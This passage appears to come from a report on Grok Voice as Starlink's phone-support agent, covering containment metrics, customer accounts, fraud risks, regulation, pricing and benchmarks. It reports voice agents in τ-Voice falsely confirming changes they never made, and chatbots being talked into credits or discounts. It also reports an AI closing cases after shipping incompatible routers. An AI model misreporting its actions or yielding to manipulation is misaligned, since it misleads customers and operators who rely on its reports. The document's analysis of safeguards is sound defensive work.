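Repeat calls can distort the rate further. Suppose a customer calls on Monday and Tuesday, gets useless advice from the AI agent both times, then calls on Wednesday and reaches a person who fixes the fault. Two of the three calls were contained, a rate of 67%, even though the AI agent didn't help the customer.

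Mei Patel's failed call in τ-Voice would also count as contained. The closeness of the 70% on Starlink's line to Think Fast 1.0's 67.3% on Sierra's leaderboard means little, because τ-Voice checks records after a call and xAI hasn't said that Starlink does.

Starlink could measure resolution better than most companies. It receives telemetry from customers' equipment, so it could count a connection fault as solved only if the dish came back online and stayed online for a week. Billing questions would need another test, such as whether the customer contacted Starlink about the same charge again.

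### From April to October

The company has published several sets of figures since the launch, and they don't fully agree.

| Date in 2026 | Calls | Handled without a person | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Not given | 70% of support inquiries | 20% of inquiries end in a purchase |
| 19 August, text of the customer story | About 20,000 on a weekday, 10,000 on a weekend day | About 70% "voice containment" | 24.5% on the English line, mid-20s overall |
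| 19 August, headline figures in the same story | 15,000 on a weekday | 60% "voice containment" | 3,000 orders a week |
| 24 August, post on X | More than 15,000 a day "resolved" | Not given | More than 3,000 orders a week, including chat |
| Mid-October | 20,000 a day | About 70% of calls | A quarter of sales calls end in an order |

The August story gives two contradictory sets of figures. At 20,000 calls a day and 70% containment, the agent handles 14,000 calls without a person. At 15,000 calls and 60%, it handles 9,000. Either way, 6,000 calls a day are left for human staff. The lower figures, which are in the headline, may be older, and whoever updated the text may have forgotten to change them. If so, the agent absorbed all the growth in calls, but this is conjecture.

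Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says Grok Is Taking Over Starlink Support* (2026) quotes the post of 24 August, in which the company said it used Grok Voice to "resolve over 15,000" support and sales calls a day. Five days earlier, the company's headline figure for all weekday calls had been 15,000. If both numbers describe the same calls, the company counted every call that Grok answered as resolved. Alternatively, it may have meant about three-quarters of 20,000 calls, slightly above the 70% in the story.

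The August figures also show how few of the calls are about sales. Five weekdays and a weekend at the higher volume make 120,000 calls a week. With a conversion rate of 24.5%, 3,000 orders would take about

3,000 / 0.245 = 12,200

sales inquiries, or roughly a tenth of all calls. The true share of sales calls may be lower, because some of the 3,000 orders came through chat, or higher, because "a few thousand" orders could mean more than 3,000. Either way, most callers probably want support, so the containment rate describes far more of them than the conversion rate does.

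The October figures appeared with a new model, Grok Voice 3.0. *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (SpaceXAI, 2026), dated 14 October, says that Grok Voice handles millions of conversations a day across Tesla and SpaceX. Starlink's 20,000 calls can be at most about 1% of those. The Starlink figures for October appear in a Chinese news report, *SpaceXAI 发布 Grok Voice 3.0* (杨, 2026), which also says that one agent can check a caller's identity and issue refunds.

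These figures can't show how well version 3.0 works for callers in general, because the company published them the day that version came out. They also match the text of the August story almost exactly. The company may have measured again and got the same results, or it may have repeated the old ones. So only two clearly separate measurements are public, one from April and one from August.

### The randomised comparison

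The best evidence of improvement is an A/B test of version 2.0, which xAI made the default on 5 August. Benzinga quotes the company as reporting "a significant increase in sales conversion rate and support containment rate" from the test, which ran on Starlink's line. An A/B test divides callers at random between two versions of a product. Both groups call during the same weeks about the same mix of problems, so a difference between them most likely comes from the product.

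This is a much better comparison than setting April's 20% conversion rate beside August's 24.5%, because a generous offer from Starlink could raise the rate without any change to the agent. In February, Tesla North reported that Starlink was offering free hardware and installation to new home customers in some parts of the US, and the August story says that call numbers rise during promotions.

The company's quoted statement doesn't include the size of the increase. "Significant" may mean large, or it may mean only that the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. With 50,000 support calls in each group, about a week's traffic at August's volume, a rise in containment from 70% to 70.6% would be statistically significant. The test measured containment, so it can't show whether version 2.0 solved more problems or just kept more callers from reaching staff.

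### Why did the 70% not move?

Version 2.0 raised containment in the A/B test, but the published rate was still about 70% in August and October. The company has not publicly explained why.

The simplest explanation is that the gain was too small to see. "About 70%" could mean anything from 67% to 73%, and the A/B result is compatible with an increase of less than a point.

The company may also have changed what it counts. In April the 70% was the share of support inquiries resolved, in August it was "voice containment", and in October it was the share of calls resolved. If a tenth of the calls in August were about sales and all of those stayed with Grok, the agent would need to contain only 67% of the support calls to reach 70% overall. The switch from resolution to containment could matter more, because a call can be contained without being resolved. If the company applied a strict test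 in April and counted every contained call in August, the agent could have become worse at solving problems while the published number stayed the same.

A third possibility is that the calls became harder. The text chatbot can diagnose faults and order parts, so customers with simple problems may no longer phone. According to the August story, the agent handles calls in several languages and markets, and adding new ones may have lowered the average rate. Keeping the rate steady would then require a better model.

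Some calls may reach a person however well the model performs. Some callers ask for a person immediately, and Starlink may reserve certain decisions for its staff, such as large refunds or disputes about who owns an account. If these calls make up a quarter of the total, the agent can handle at most 75% of calls without a transfer, so a rate of 70% is already close to the maximum.

The explanations could all be true, and the first two are enough to account for the published numbers. Starlink could test the others by publishing the rate for each language and type of problem, along with the reason for every transfer.

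### What customers report

Little independent evidence exists about the phone line, and most of it concerns text support. The most useful account comes from a DishyTech reviewer who has been a Starlink customer for more than five years. The reviewer writes that response times have "improved dramatically" since Starlink introduced the AI and call centres. When the reviewer couldn't change the plan on a new kit, a few minutes with the chatbot didn't help, but the resulting ticket was settled within 24 hours. The reviewer estimates that this might have taken days or a week a couple of years earlier.

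According to the same review, when customers with older V3 equipment report a dead router, the AI tends to send them the newer V4 router, which doesn't work with it. DishyTech said this had gone on for more than eight months and left customers offline for days or weeks.

These were ticket cases, and the review doesn't establish that the phone agent makes the same mistake. But they show how a company could count a failure as a success. The AI diagnoses the fault, ships a router and closes the case without human involvement. The customer discovers the problem only when the parcel arrives, so a measure that covers only the conversation would not include it.

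In November 2026, customers reported that Grok had given them discounts. Tech Times UK's *Starlink Users Turn to Elon Musk's Grok AI to Fight Rising Bills* (2026) describes a test by Jon Martindale, a reporter for the technology magazine PCMag. He wrote to Starlink's support chatbot that new customers were getting discounts and asked whether he should cancel and sign up again under his wife's name. The chatbot took £24 off his £80 monthly bill. A Reddit user asked it to match the price at a neighbour's address, and the bill fell from $55 to $38.50. A customer in California reported $39 off.

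The first two discounts are exactly 30%. The third is also 30% if the Californian had the top home plan, which DishyTech lists at $130 a month. This suggests that Starlink had set a standard discount for customers who complain, and that the chatbot was applying it instead of haggling. A fourth customer's $250 credit doesn't fit the pattern.

The phone agent can also grant credits. A caller who gets a credit will probably not need a human agent, so granting credits freely could by itself raise the containment rate. The published figures don't include how much Grok gives away in credits, or how often a human agent would have refused them.

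### Calls that still need people

In the filing for its stock-market listing, SpaceX counted about 10.3 million Starlink subscribers at the end of March 2026. By late August, Musk put the number above 13 million, according to Benzinga. At 120,000 calls a week, the line gets fewer than one call a week for every hundred subscribers, based on Musk's figure. Many subscribers live outside the US and may never call the line, so its results can't represent Starlink's support as a whole.

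The August story calls Starlink's support "a staffing puzzle" but doesn't give staff numbers from before or after Grok arrived. If an average call takes ten minutes, the 6,000 daily calls that Grok doesn't contain take 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour shifts without breaks. The 14,000 calls it does contain would take about 290 more shifts. That isn't an estimate of lost jobs, because many of those customers might have sent a ticket or given up if they had faced a long queue for a person.

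SpaceXSI (2026) reported in September on another operation, its own support desk, which it had merged with that of the coding tool Cursor. The desk was receiving 175% more tickets without having hired anyone. The company credited Grok Bot, its AI agent for office work, and said it might otherwise have hired 200 people. Staff first limited Grok Bot to internal notes and approved every action that would change anything. The August story about Starlink mentions no such trial period for the phone agent.

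## What can go wrong for callers, and which rules apply?

Starlink's phone agent can ship a router or credit an account without a person's approval, so its mistakes can lead to wrong shipments or credits as well as wrong information. At launch, xAI called the model especially suitable for "high-stakes scenarios that demand precise data entry". The tests of how well it takes down names and addresses give little support for that claim.

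### Misheard names and numbers

If the agent mishears an account number, it will usually find no account, and the caller will get no help. A wrong number that belongs to another customer is worse, because the agent may read out that customer's details or change their order, and they may not notice until something fails to arrive.

Think Fast 1.0 often misheard details in τ-Elicitation, and checking them fixed fewer than half of the errors. xAI wrote in April that the model collects account numbers and street addresses "seamlessly", even from fast speakers and people with strong accents, but gave no error rate.

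Since read-back isn't enough, a business should add checks to the tools, where the model can't skip them. The lookup tool could return an account only if the account number and surname both match. One misheard digit would then usually produce no match instead of a stranger's account. Callers could also type digits on the keypad or confirm a new address by text message. These steps take time, so they make more sense for a change of address than for a question about prices.

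Read-back can also leak information. The agent should check the caller's identity before reading out the address on file, because whoever is on the line will hear it. Repeating what the caller has just said reveals nothing new.

### False confirmations

Some agents in τ-Voice said they had made changes when they hadn't. A caller would have no reason to ring back until something went wrong, such as a parcel going to the wrong address. The τ-Voice calls predate Think Fast 1.0, so they don't measure how often it makes this mistake.

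OpenAI tests for this error in its guide to evaluating GPT-Live. In one example, a caller books a table for 7 August and immediately corrects the date to the 6th. To pass, the agent must create exactly one reservation, for the 6th, and confirm it only after the booking tool has succeeded. The evaluator checks the tool call and the reservation record as well as the agent's words. OpenAI also warns that an echo on the line can make an agent book twice.

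A business can run similar checks on live calls, using a program that compares each transcript with the log of tool calls and flags any change the agent announced but no tool made. The flag may come too late to keep the caller from hearing the false claim, but staff could still correct the order before it ships. The order system can also text the customer whenever a record changes, so a customer who is promised a change but gets no text knows to ask. To prevent double bookings, the booking tool can reject an identical request made within a few minutes of the first.

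### Callers who lie

A fraudster who passes as a customer could collect a replacement dish, claim a refund, or change the contact details and lock the real customer out. Some dishonest callers could also try to talk the agent into a credit without impersonating anyone.

There is little evidence of how well Think Fast 1.0 resists them. The closest evidence comes from DuplexWorld, where it passed 45% of the calls in which it had to refuse a request, though a call could also fail for reasons other than the agent giving in. The only example under "Harder to fool" in xAI's announcement is the question about months with the letter X, which tests attention to spelling, not the ability to spot an impostor.

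Starlink's text chatbot gave a reporter his discount after he told it a story it probably couldn't check. A phone agent with the same tools could face the same request thousands of times. A story that works once may well work again, because every caller reaches the same model. If 1% of Starlink's 20,000 weekday calls ended in an undeserved $20 credit, the company would lose $4,000 each weekday.

A written instruction such as "never refund more than $50" is weak protection, because the model may misapply it or a caller may persuade the model to ignore it. If the refund tool enforces the limit, it applies even when the model requests a larger refund. The tool should also limit total refunds per account each month and across the whole line each day, or a fraudster can get around the limit by calling repeatedly. The tool that changes an address or phone number can first require a one-time code,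 which the system sends to the contact details already on file. Recognising the caller's voice is a poor substitute, since software can imitate voices.

Strict identity checks also shut out some real customers. Someone whose Starlink dish has failed may be unable to open an email, so the verification code has to go by text. People who have lost their phone need another way to reach staff.

### Callers who need a person

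An agent that can't solve a problem may keep suggesting fixes until the caller gives up. CBS News reported that roughly 70% of Americans find automated phone systems frustrating compared with human staff. TCPAWorld's *TALK TO A HUMAN OR PAY THE PRICE* (2025) attributes the figure to a Data for Progress survey. The figure covers automated phone systems in general, so it is evidence of what callers expect, not of how Grok treats them. Starlink offers transfers and callbacks, but neither it nor xAI has published how many callers ask for one or how long they wait.

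Callers should be able to reach a person without depending on the model. If the agent struggles with a caller's accent, it may also misunderstand "I want to speak to someone", so the phone system should accept a key press too. The program can also transfer a caller automatically after two failed attempts at identification. A company that judges its agent by containment, the share of calls handled without a human, has a reason to avoid both measures.

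### What xAI has published about safety

xAI does publish safety evaluations for some of its models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) came out on 7 April, 16 days before Think Fast 1.0. It covers malicious use, loss of control, and potentially dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical and biological weapons. xAI doesn't appear to have published a card for Think Fast 1.0, and its launch announcement mentions no safety evaluation.

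The Grok 4.20 results can't replace one because they concern a different model. A business choosing a phone agent also needs other figures, such as how often the agent opens the wrong account, claims to have made a change it didn't make, or gives a refund it should refuse.

xAI's developer guide leaves much of the protection to the business, whose own program runs or rejects each custom tool call. The guide's rule about returning every tool result first does make it less likely that the agent will confirm half-finished work. The uninterruptible opening sentence is a good place to say that the caller is talking to an AI and that the company is recording the call.

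### Laws, rulings and proposals

Only some of the rules are binding so far, and different rules cover different calls. A call is inbound if the customer calls the company and outbound if the company calls the customer.

| Rule or case | Status in December 2026 | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duty to disclose an AI | Binding since 2 August 2026 | Inbound and outbound |
| FCC ruling on AI voices | In effect since February 2024 | Outbound only |
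| California Invasion of Privacy Act | Binding, but its reach over AI suppliers is in dispute | Inbound and outbound |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Canadian decision of 2024, binding only on the parties | Website chat |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act | Proposed law, with no sign of passage | Inbound and outbound |
| FCC call-centre rules | Proposed in April 2026, with no sign of adoption | Customer-service calls |

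### Europe's duty to disclose

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. EU lawmakers postponed most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems in June 2026 but did not change this duty, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

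The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to comply on the phone. They aren't binding but are meant to guide the national authorities that enforce the Act. The agent should state at the start of the call that it is an AI. Calling itself just an "assistant" isn't enough, nor is a special tone or a line in the terms and conditions. In riskier settings, such as complaints handling or insurance, the agent will probably have to remind the caller later. If Starlink's line serves people in the EU, its reported greeting, in which the agent calls itself an AI assistant, would pass as an opening notice.

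The provider of a phone agent may be the business that built it, even if xAI supplied the model. In one of the Commission's examples, an organisation that develops a chatbot in-house and puts it into service under its own name counts as a provider. A hotel that built a booking line on xAI's API would probably count as one too, so it shouldn't assume that xAI has handled the notice.

Two related duties could also apply. Providers must put a machine-readable mark in synthetic audio, and the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The mark is meant for software, so it doesn't replace the spoken notice. Companies must tell people when they use emotion recognition on them, so a European business that used Grok to detect frustration in callers' voices, as LiveKit suggested, might need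 a second notice.

### American rules for calls in and out

The FCC's ruling of 8 February 2024 applies to calls that companies make. It places AI-generated voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's restrictions on "artificial or prerecorded" voices. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) explains that a company therefore needs a person's prior written consent before it makes a telemarketing call with an AI voice, unless an exemption applies. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that robocalls with AI voices remain legal within those restrictions, contrary to some headlines.

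This ruling doesn't cover calls that customers make to 1-888-GO-STARLINK, but it would apply if Grok phoned a customer to sell a faster plan. The ruling has less authority than it did in 2024 because the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act. A court could still decide for itself that synthetic speech is an artificial voice, which is a natural reading of the words.

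The Keep Call Centers in America Act would also cover inbound calls. Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced it on 29 July 2025, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee (U.S. Congress, *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, 2025). Businesses would have to disclose at the start of a call that an AI or an overseas agent was handling it. The caller could then ask for a person in the US by pressing one key or using a command such as "agent", according to TCPAWorld's *Who wants to talk to AI?* (2025). Each year, companies would have to certify to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, that they had complied. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

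On 23 April 2026, the FCC proposed limits on foreign call centres in *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026). Callers would get the right to a US-based agent, and only US call centres could handle sensitive requests such as password changes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Limit Offshore Customer Service* (2026). Marashlian's *FCC Proposes Sweeping New Call Center Onshoring Rules* says the rules would cover broadband companies, so they might apply to Starlink. Their effect on Grok would depend on whether the FCC counted software on American servers as a US-based agent. If it didn't, Starlink would have to send password changes to human staff.

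### Who else is listening?

California's Invasion of Privacy Act prohibits recording a confidential call without everyone's consent, and it prohibits outsiders from intercepting a call. Callers are now suing AI suppliers under this law, arguing that a supplier that can use the calls for its own purposes is an outsider, even if the company on the other end allowed it on the call.

*Ambriz v. Google* concerns Google software that processed calls between customers and human agents at companies including Verizon and Home Depot. In February 2025 a federal court in California let the case proceed. Google said it didn't train its models on the calls without its business customers' consent. The law firm Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that the court held the alleged "capability" to do so was enough at that stage. The court did not decide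 whether Google had broken the law.

The case was still at the complaint stage in 2026. In June Google asked the court to dismiss the third amended complaint, arguing that its customers had told callers about recording and outside service providers, according to the legal news service MLex (*Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails*, 2026). The plaintiffs answered in August that Google had to get consent itself and couldn't rely on its customers' policies (MLex, *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say*, 2026). Google replied on 10 September, and no ruling has come to light since.

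*Thompson v. SoundHound AI* is closer to Grok's situation because the AI answered the phone. The plaintiff says she called a Chipotle restaurant and reached an agent from SoundHound, which took her name and card number and kept the conversation to improve its models. A notice told her that the call "will be recorded", but she argues that it did not tell her another company would use the call for its own purposes. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, note that she quotes SoundHound's privacy policy as evidence. No court has yet tested these allegations.

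Other rulings have favored the companies. Aiello's *The Collapse of Capability Theory* contrasts *Ambriz* with *Popa v. Microsoft*, decided six months later, in which a federal appeals court found that routine website tracking had caused no actual harm. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) presents a June 2026 ruling in a case against Papa John's as a further sign that rulings are shifting in companies' favor, though the article is advice for companies defending such claims.

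xAI's own disclosures could matter in a case like *Thompson*. In xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Voice* (2026), which covers Think Fast 2.0, the company states that it trained the model partly on text and audio from users' interactions, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. It doesn't specify whether "users" include people who phone a business that runs on Grok. If they do, many will have no xAI account in which to opt out. At Starlink, xAI could argue that it isn't an outsider, because SpaceX owns both. It would have a harder time saying so about an independent restaurant's calls. A cautious restaurant would find out from its contract whether xAI may train on the calls, and name xAI in the opening notice if so.

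### Who pays for a false statement?

A Canadian case held the company that deployed a chatbot responsible for the chatbot's false statements to a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund.

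In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called that "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one page against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

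Other courts don't have to follow the decision, which concerned a text chatbot that misstated a policy. But its reasoning extends easily to a voice agent that falsely confirms a change of address. The caller would still have to show a loss from relying on the statement, such as the cost of a missing parcel.

Customers would find it harder to prove what an agent said on the phone. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but a caller usually has only a memory of the conversation, while the company may hold the recording and the log of tool calls. A caller who has just changed an address or agreed a refund would therefore benefit from asking the agent for written confirmation before hanging up.

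## What does it cost, and which later models overtook it?

At launch, xAI promised "unparalleled cost effectiveness" but didn't announce a price. xAI's *Voice Agent API*, a price page from May 2026, lists a flat rate of $0.05 per minute of audio, or $3.00 an hour. xAI had set the same price for its first voice API in December 2025.

Grok's calls in Artificial Analysis's τ-Voice test averaged 5.6 minutes, so a six-minute call is a reasonable example. With Think Fast 1.0 it cost

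6 × $0.05 = $0.30

A phone number from xAI added one cent a minute, according to *Grok Voice Agent Builder pricing*, a summary of the July price list by the software vendor eesel AI. That brings the call to $0.36.

### Which tool calls cost extra?

On its May price page, xAI warned that tool calls, including function calls, cost extra. The model uses function calls to reach a business's own software. But SpaceXSI's October price list, *Pricing*, gives prices only for tools that run on the company's own servers. A web search costs half a cent, and a search of documents the business has uploaded costs a quarter of a cent. Function calls have no listed price, so the address lookup and the router order for the Birch Road caller would probably add nothing to xAI's bill.

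Searches of X are harder to budget for. In July, xAI charged $5 per 1,000 searches. By October it was charging $5 per 1,000 posts retrieved, so a search that returns 20 posts costs ten cents, which is more than the price of a minute of conversation.

The company also charges $0.004 for each "text input", a term it doesn't define in the price list. If the term includes the results that a business's program returns after a tool call, ten lookups would add four cents.

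### Why token prices are harder to predict

In June, Artificial Analysis published these costs per hour of input audio:

| Model and reasoning setting | Cost per hour |
|---|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (minimal) | $1.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (high) | $1.75 |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | $3.00 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 (high) | $4.14 |

Grok cost less per hour than OpenAI's model but about 70% more than Google's Gemini. It completed 52.1% of τ-Voice tasks, against 37.7% for Gemini at high reasoning, but dividing hourly cost by pass rate still gives a higher figure for Grok ($5.76) than for Gemini ($4.64), so "unparalleled" was an exaggeration.

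To calculate these costs, Artificial Analysis runs 40 Big Bench Audio questions and scales the bill to an hour of questions, according to *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the Chinese edition of its leaderboard. The model's replies come on top of that hour, so the figures aren't the cost of an hour on the phone. Grok's figure is 60 times its price per minute, while the others depend on the length of the model's replies.

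OpenAI and Google charge by the token, and the model's speech costs about four times as much as the caller's. For GPT-Realtime-2, Artificial Analysis lists $1.15 for an hour of incoming audio and $4.61 for an hour of outgoing audio. At those prices, a six-minute call costs $0.23 if the caller talks for four minutes and the agent for two, and $0.35 if those times are reversed. The same call cost $0.30 with Think Fast 1.0, regardless of who talked more.

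The real bill could be higher, because token charges can also cover hidden reasoning and the earlier conversation, which the model processes again for each reply. A business can't know how much these add until it has run some typical calls.

GPT-Realtime-1.5 has the same audio prices as GPT-Realtime-2, yet it cost $11.44 per hour of questions, compared with $4.14 for GPT-Realtime-2 at high reasoning. At those prices, $11.44 would pay for more than two hours of spoken replies per hour of questions. A model that gives long answers to puzzles may give shorter ones when it books a table, so the gap on real calls could be much smaller.

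### Think Fast 2.0 and Grok Voice 3.0

xAI released Think Fast 2.0, which it now calls Grok Voice 2.0, on 29 July 2026. Grok Voice 3.0 followed on 14 October. Both cost $0.08 a minute, 60% more than version 1.0. All the test results below come from Artificial Analysis, and the τ-Voice scores are all from version 1.0 of that benchmark.

| | Think Fast 1.0 | Think Fast 2.0 | Grok Voice 3.0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
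| Six-minute call | $0.30 | $0.48 | $0.48 |
| Time to first audio | 1.25 s | 0.70 s | 0.81 s |
| Spoken puzzles (Big Bench Audio) | 97.1% | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| Turn-taking (Full Duplex Bench) | 77.8% | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Simulated calls (τ-Voice 1.0) | 52.1% | 56.5% | 71.6% |
| Tasks completed with real people (Arena) | 80.7% | 94.7% | 94.8% |

Version 2.0 mainly fixed how Grok handled conversation. Its turn-taking score rose by 17 points, which removed version 1.0's clearest weakness in automated tests. xAI says reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behaviour, made it speak in shorter sentences and ask one question at a time.

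The τ-Voice score rose by 4.4 points, which could be partly chance. The Speech Agent Arena score rose much more, from 80.7% to 94.7%, and Artificial Analysis ranked version 2.0 first there for task success in August. The Arena's tasks are simpler and its callers are real people, so better listening and timing may have helped more there than in τ-Voice.

xAI also tested the new model's transcription on thousands of short phrases in 24 languages and reported a 1.4-fold improvement over version 1.0. It claimed an advantage of about tenfold over dedicated speech recognisers in noisy conditions. Both results come from xAI's own test, and an average over short phrases doesn't show how often the model gets a whole email address right.

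Grok Voice 3.0 made the larger jump in τ-Voice, scoring 19.5 points above version 1.0. Both scores come from the same evaluator, and the difference is well beyond what chance would explain. Riley (2026), covering the release for the technology news site SiliconANGLE, also reports a result from another evaluator, the software company ServiceNow. Grok Voice 3.0 had the highest accuracy, 74%, on ServiceNow's EVA-Bench, which has more than 200 business scenarios.

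OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 was still slightly ahead on τ-Voice in October, scoring 74.5% when it used GPT-6 Astra for reasoning. Its three-point lead is too small to show that it was better.

### Is the higher price worth paying?

The answer depends mostly on what a failed call costs the business. Suppose its calls are about as hard as those in τ-Voice, and each failure takes $5 of an employee's time to put right. With version 1.0, the average cost per call would be

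$0.30 + 0.479 × $5 = $2.70

Version 2.0 would cost $2.66 and version 3.0 would cost $1.90. If the calls were more like the Arena's simple bookings, version 2.0 would already cut the average cost from about $1.27 to $0.75.

This calculation leaves out undetected failures, such as an agent confirming a change it never made. Those can cost far more than $5, which strengthens the case for the more accurate model.

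Some customers paid the higher price without choosing to. Developers can request a particular version of Grok Voice or use the name "grok-voice-latest", which xAI points to whichever model it prefers. xAI moved that name to version 2.0 on 5 August and told developers they didn't need to do anything. If a business made 10,000 six-minute calls a month, its bill would have risen from $3,000 to $4,800 unless it had specified version 1.0. The move to version 3.0 in October didn't change the price.

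### Can developers still use version 1.0?

xAI no longer offers it in its documentation. The model list in xAI's *Speech to Speech*, the current developer guide, has Grok Voice 3.0 as the flagship and 2.0 as "deprecated", the usual label for software that a company plans to withdraw. Version 1.0 appears neither there nor in the October price list.

The change took less than three months. Tech Dev Notes (2026), which tracks updates to xAI's documentation, listed Think Fast 1.0 as the "previous-generation" model on the day its successor came out. Four days earlier, xAI had removed the older Grok Voice Fast 1.0 from its documentation, according to the log in Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs*.

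A missing entry doesn't prove that xAI has switched the model off. A program that still requests version 1.0 by name might reach the old model, reach a newer one or get an error. A developer could find out with one test call. Even if it still works, version 1.0 is a poor choice for a new business phone line.

This also makes the April and June results hard to check. Artificial Analysis has dropped versions 1.0 and 2.0 from its leaderboard, and researchers may no longer be able to measure, for example, how much reasoning helped version 1.0.

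### The standings in December 2026

The company Phonic now has the two highest-ranked models on Artificial Analysis's index. Grok Voice 3.0 is third.

| Model | Index | Arena task success | Arena preference rating | Time to first audio | Cost per hour of input audio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phonic 1.1 (High) | 90.1 | 93.0% | 1051 | 0.80 s | $4.20 |
| Phonic 1 (High) | 88.9 | 93.8% | 1014 | 0.61 s | $4.20 |
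| Grok Voice 3.0 | 85.5 | 94.8% | 1062 | 0.81 s | $4.80 |
| Gemini 4 Live (High) | 84.7 | 90.8% | 949 | 0.39 s | $4.15 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra) | 83.3 | 88.3% | 984 | 1.34 s | $5.83 |

Grok Voice 3.0 has the highest task success rate on the leaderboard. Its preference rating is also close to the top, whereas version 1.0's ranked 15th in August.

The index is a poor guide for a business with simple calls. Google's Gemini 3.8 Live scores only 76.0 on it, but completed 94.6% of its Arena tasks and has a preference rating of 1063, practically the same as Grok Voice 3.0's. It costs $0.84 an hour, about a sixth of Grok Voice 3.0's price. It is weak at complicated work, passing just 30.1% of the tasks in τ-Voice 1.0. That would probably be noticeable to a telecom company, but might never be to a restaurant that takes bookings.

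### Why June's 75.7 isn't December's 75.7

Think Fast 1.0 scored 75.7 on the index in June. Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus has the same score in December, but the two numbers measure different things. Artificial Analysis gives the history in Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音基准测试方法论*, the Chinese edition of its methodology:

| Period in 2026 | Equally weighted parts of the index |
|---|---|
| From June | Big Bench Audio, Full Duplex Bench, τ-Voice 1.0 |
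| Part of August | The same three, plus Arena preference |
| August to December | Big Bench Audio, τ-Voice 1.0, Arena preference, Arena task success |
| From December | The same four, but with τ-Voice 2.0 and recalculated Arena results |

These revisions can change a model's score by several points even when the model stays the same. Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus scored 69.5 in November and gained more than six points from the December revision, while Grok Voice 3.0 fell from 86.9 to 85.5.

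The August revision would have hurt Think Fast 1.0, because it brought in the preference votes. To include them, Artificial Analysis converts a model's rating, R, into the percentage of people who would be expected to prefer it to a model rated 800:

100 / (1 + 10^((800 − R) / 400))

This gives 56 for version 1.0's rating of 839. Averaging that with its results for puzzles, simulated calls and Arena tasks gives an index score of about 71.4, just over four points below its June score.

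The June formula allows a fairer comparison over time, because Grok Voice 3.0 has results on all three original tests. On that formula, version 1.0 scores 75.7, version 2.0 scores 82.9 and version 3.0 scores 89.0. Phonic's models, which lead an index that no longer measures turn-taking directly, can't be included because they have no Full Duplex Bench result.

### τ-Voice 2.0

The new version of τ-Voice has 150 tasks instead of 278, with 50 each for the airline, the shop and the telecom provider. GPT-5.5 plays the caller instead of GPT-4.1, and the caller speaks in one of two voices, down from seven. A call can last up to 40 minutes. If the simulated caller contradicts its instructions, Artificial Analysis discards the call and runs it again, up to three times.

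This last change removes some failures the agent didn't cause, like those Ray and colleagues traced to the simulated caller in version 1.0. But a test with two voices can reveal less about how well a model handles accents.

Artificial Analysis warns that scores from τ-Voice 1.0 and 2.0 aren't comparable, but its leaderboard makes them easy to confuse. The chart is labelled τ-Voice 2.0, while the table below it has the same τ-Voice scores as in November, when the index used version 1.0.

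GPT-Realtime-1.5 offers a way to check which version the table uses, because Artificial Analysis fixes its preference rating at 1000, which converts to 76.0. Its November results, including 38.8% on τ-Voice, reproduce its published index score exactly:

(81.4 + 38.8 + 76.0 + 85.1) / 4 = 70.3

Averaging its December results with the same 38.8% would give 71.0, but the published score is 68.8. That fits only if it scored about 30% on τ-Voice 2.0. The table's 38.8% is therefore a version 1.0 score, as are Grok Voice 3.0's 71.6% and GPT-Live-1's 74.5%.

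The same calculation gives approximate version 2.0 scores for other models. These scores could be off by a few points because the preference ratings in the index may differ slightly from those in the table.

| Model | τ-Voice score in the table | τ-Voice 2.0, calculated from the index |
|---|---:|---:|
| Phonic 1.1 (High) | 82.8% | about 87% |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra) | 74.5% | about 81% |
| Gemini 4 Live (High) | 75.0% | about 79% |
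| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | about 67% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 38.8% | about 30% |

Some models score higher on the new version and others score lower, so no fixed adjustment can convert an old score to a new one. Think Fast 1.0 might have scored above or below 52.1% on version 2.0. The calculated 67% for Grok Voice 3.0 is close to the 67.3% that xAI announced for Think Fast 1.0 in April, but the tasks, the caller and the evaluator were different.

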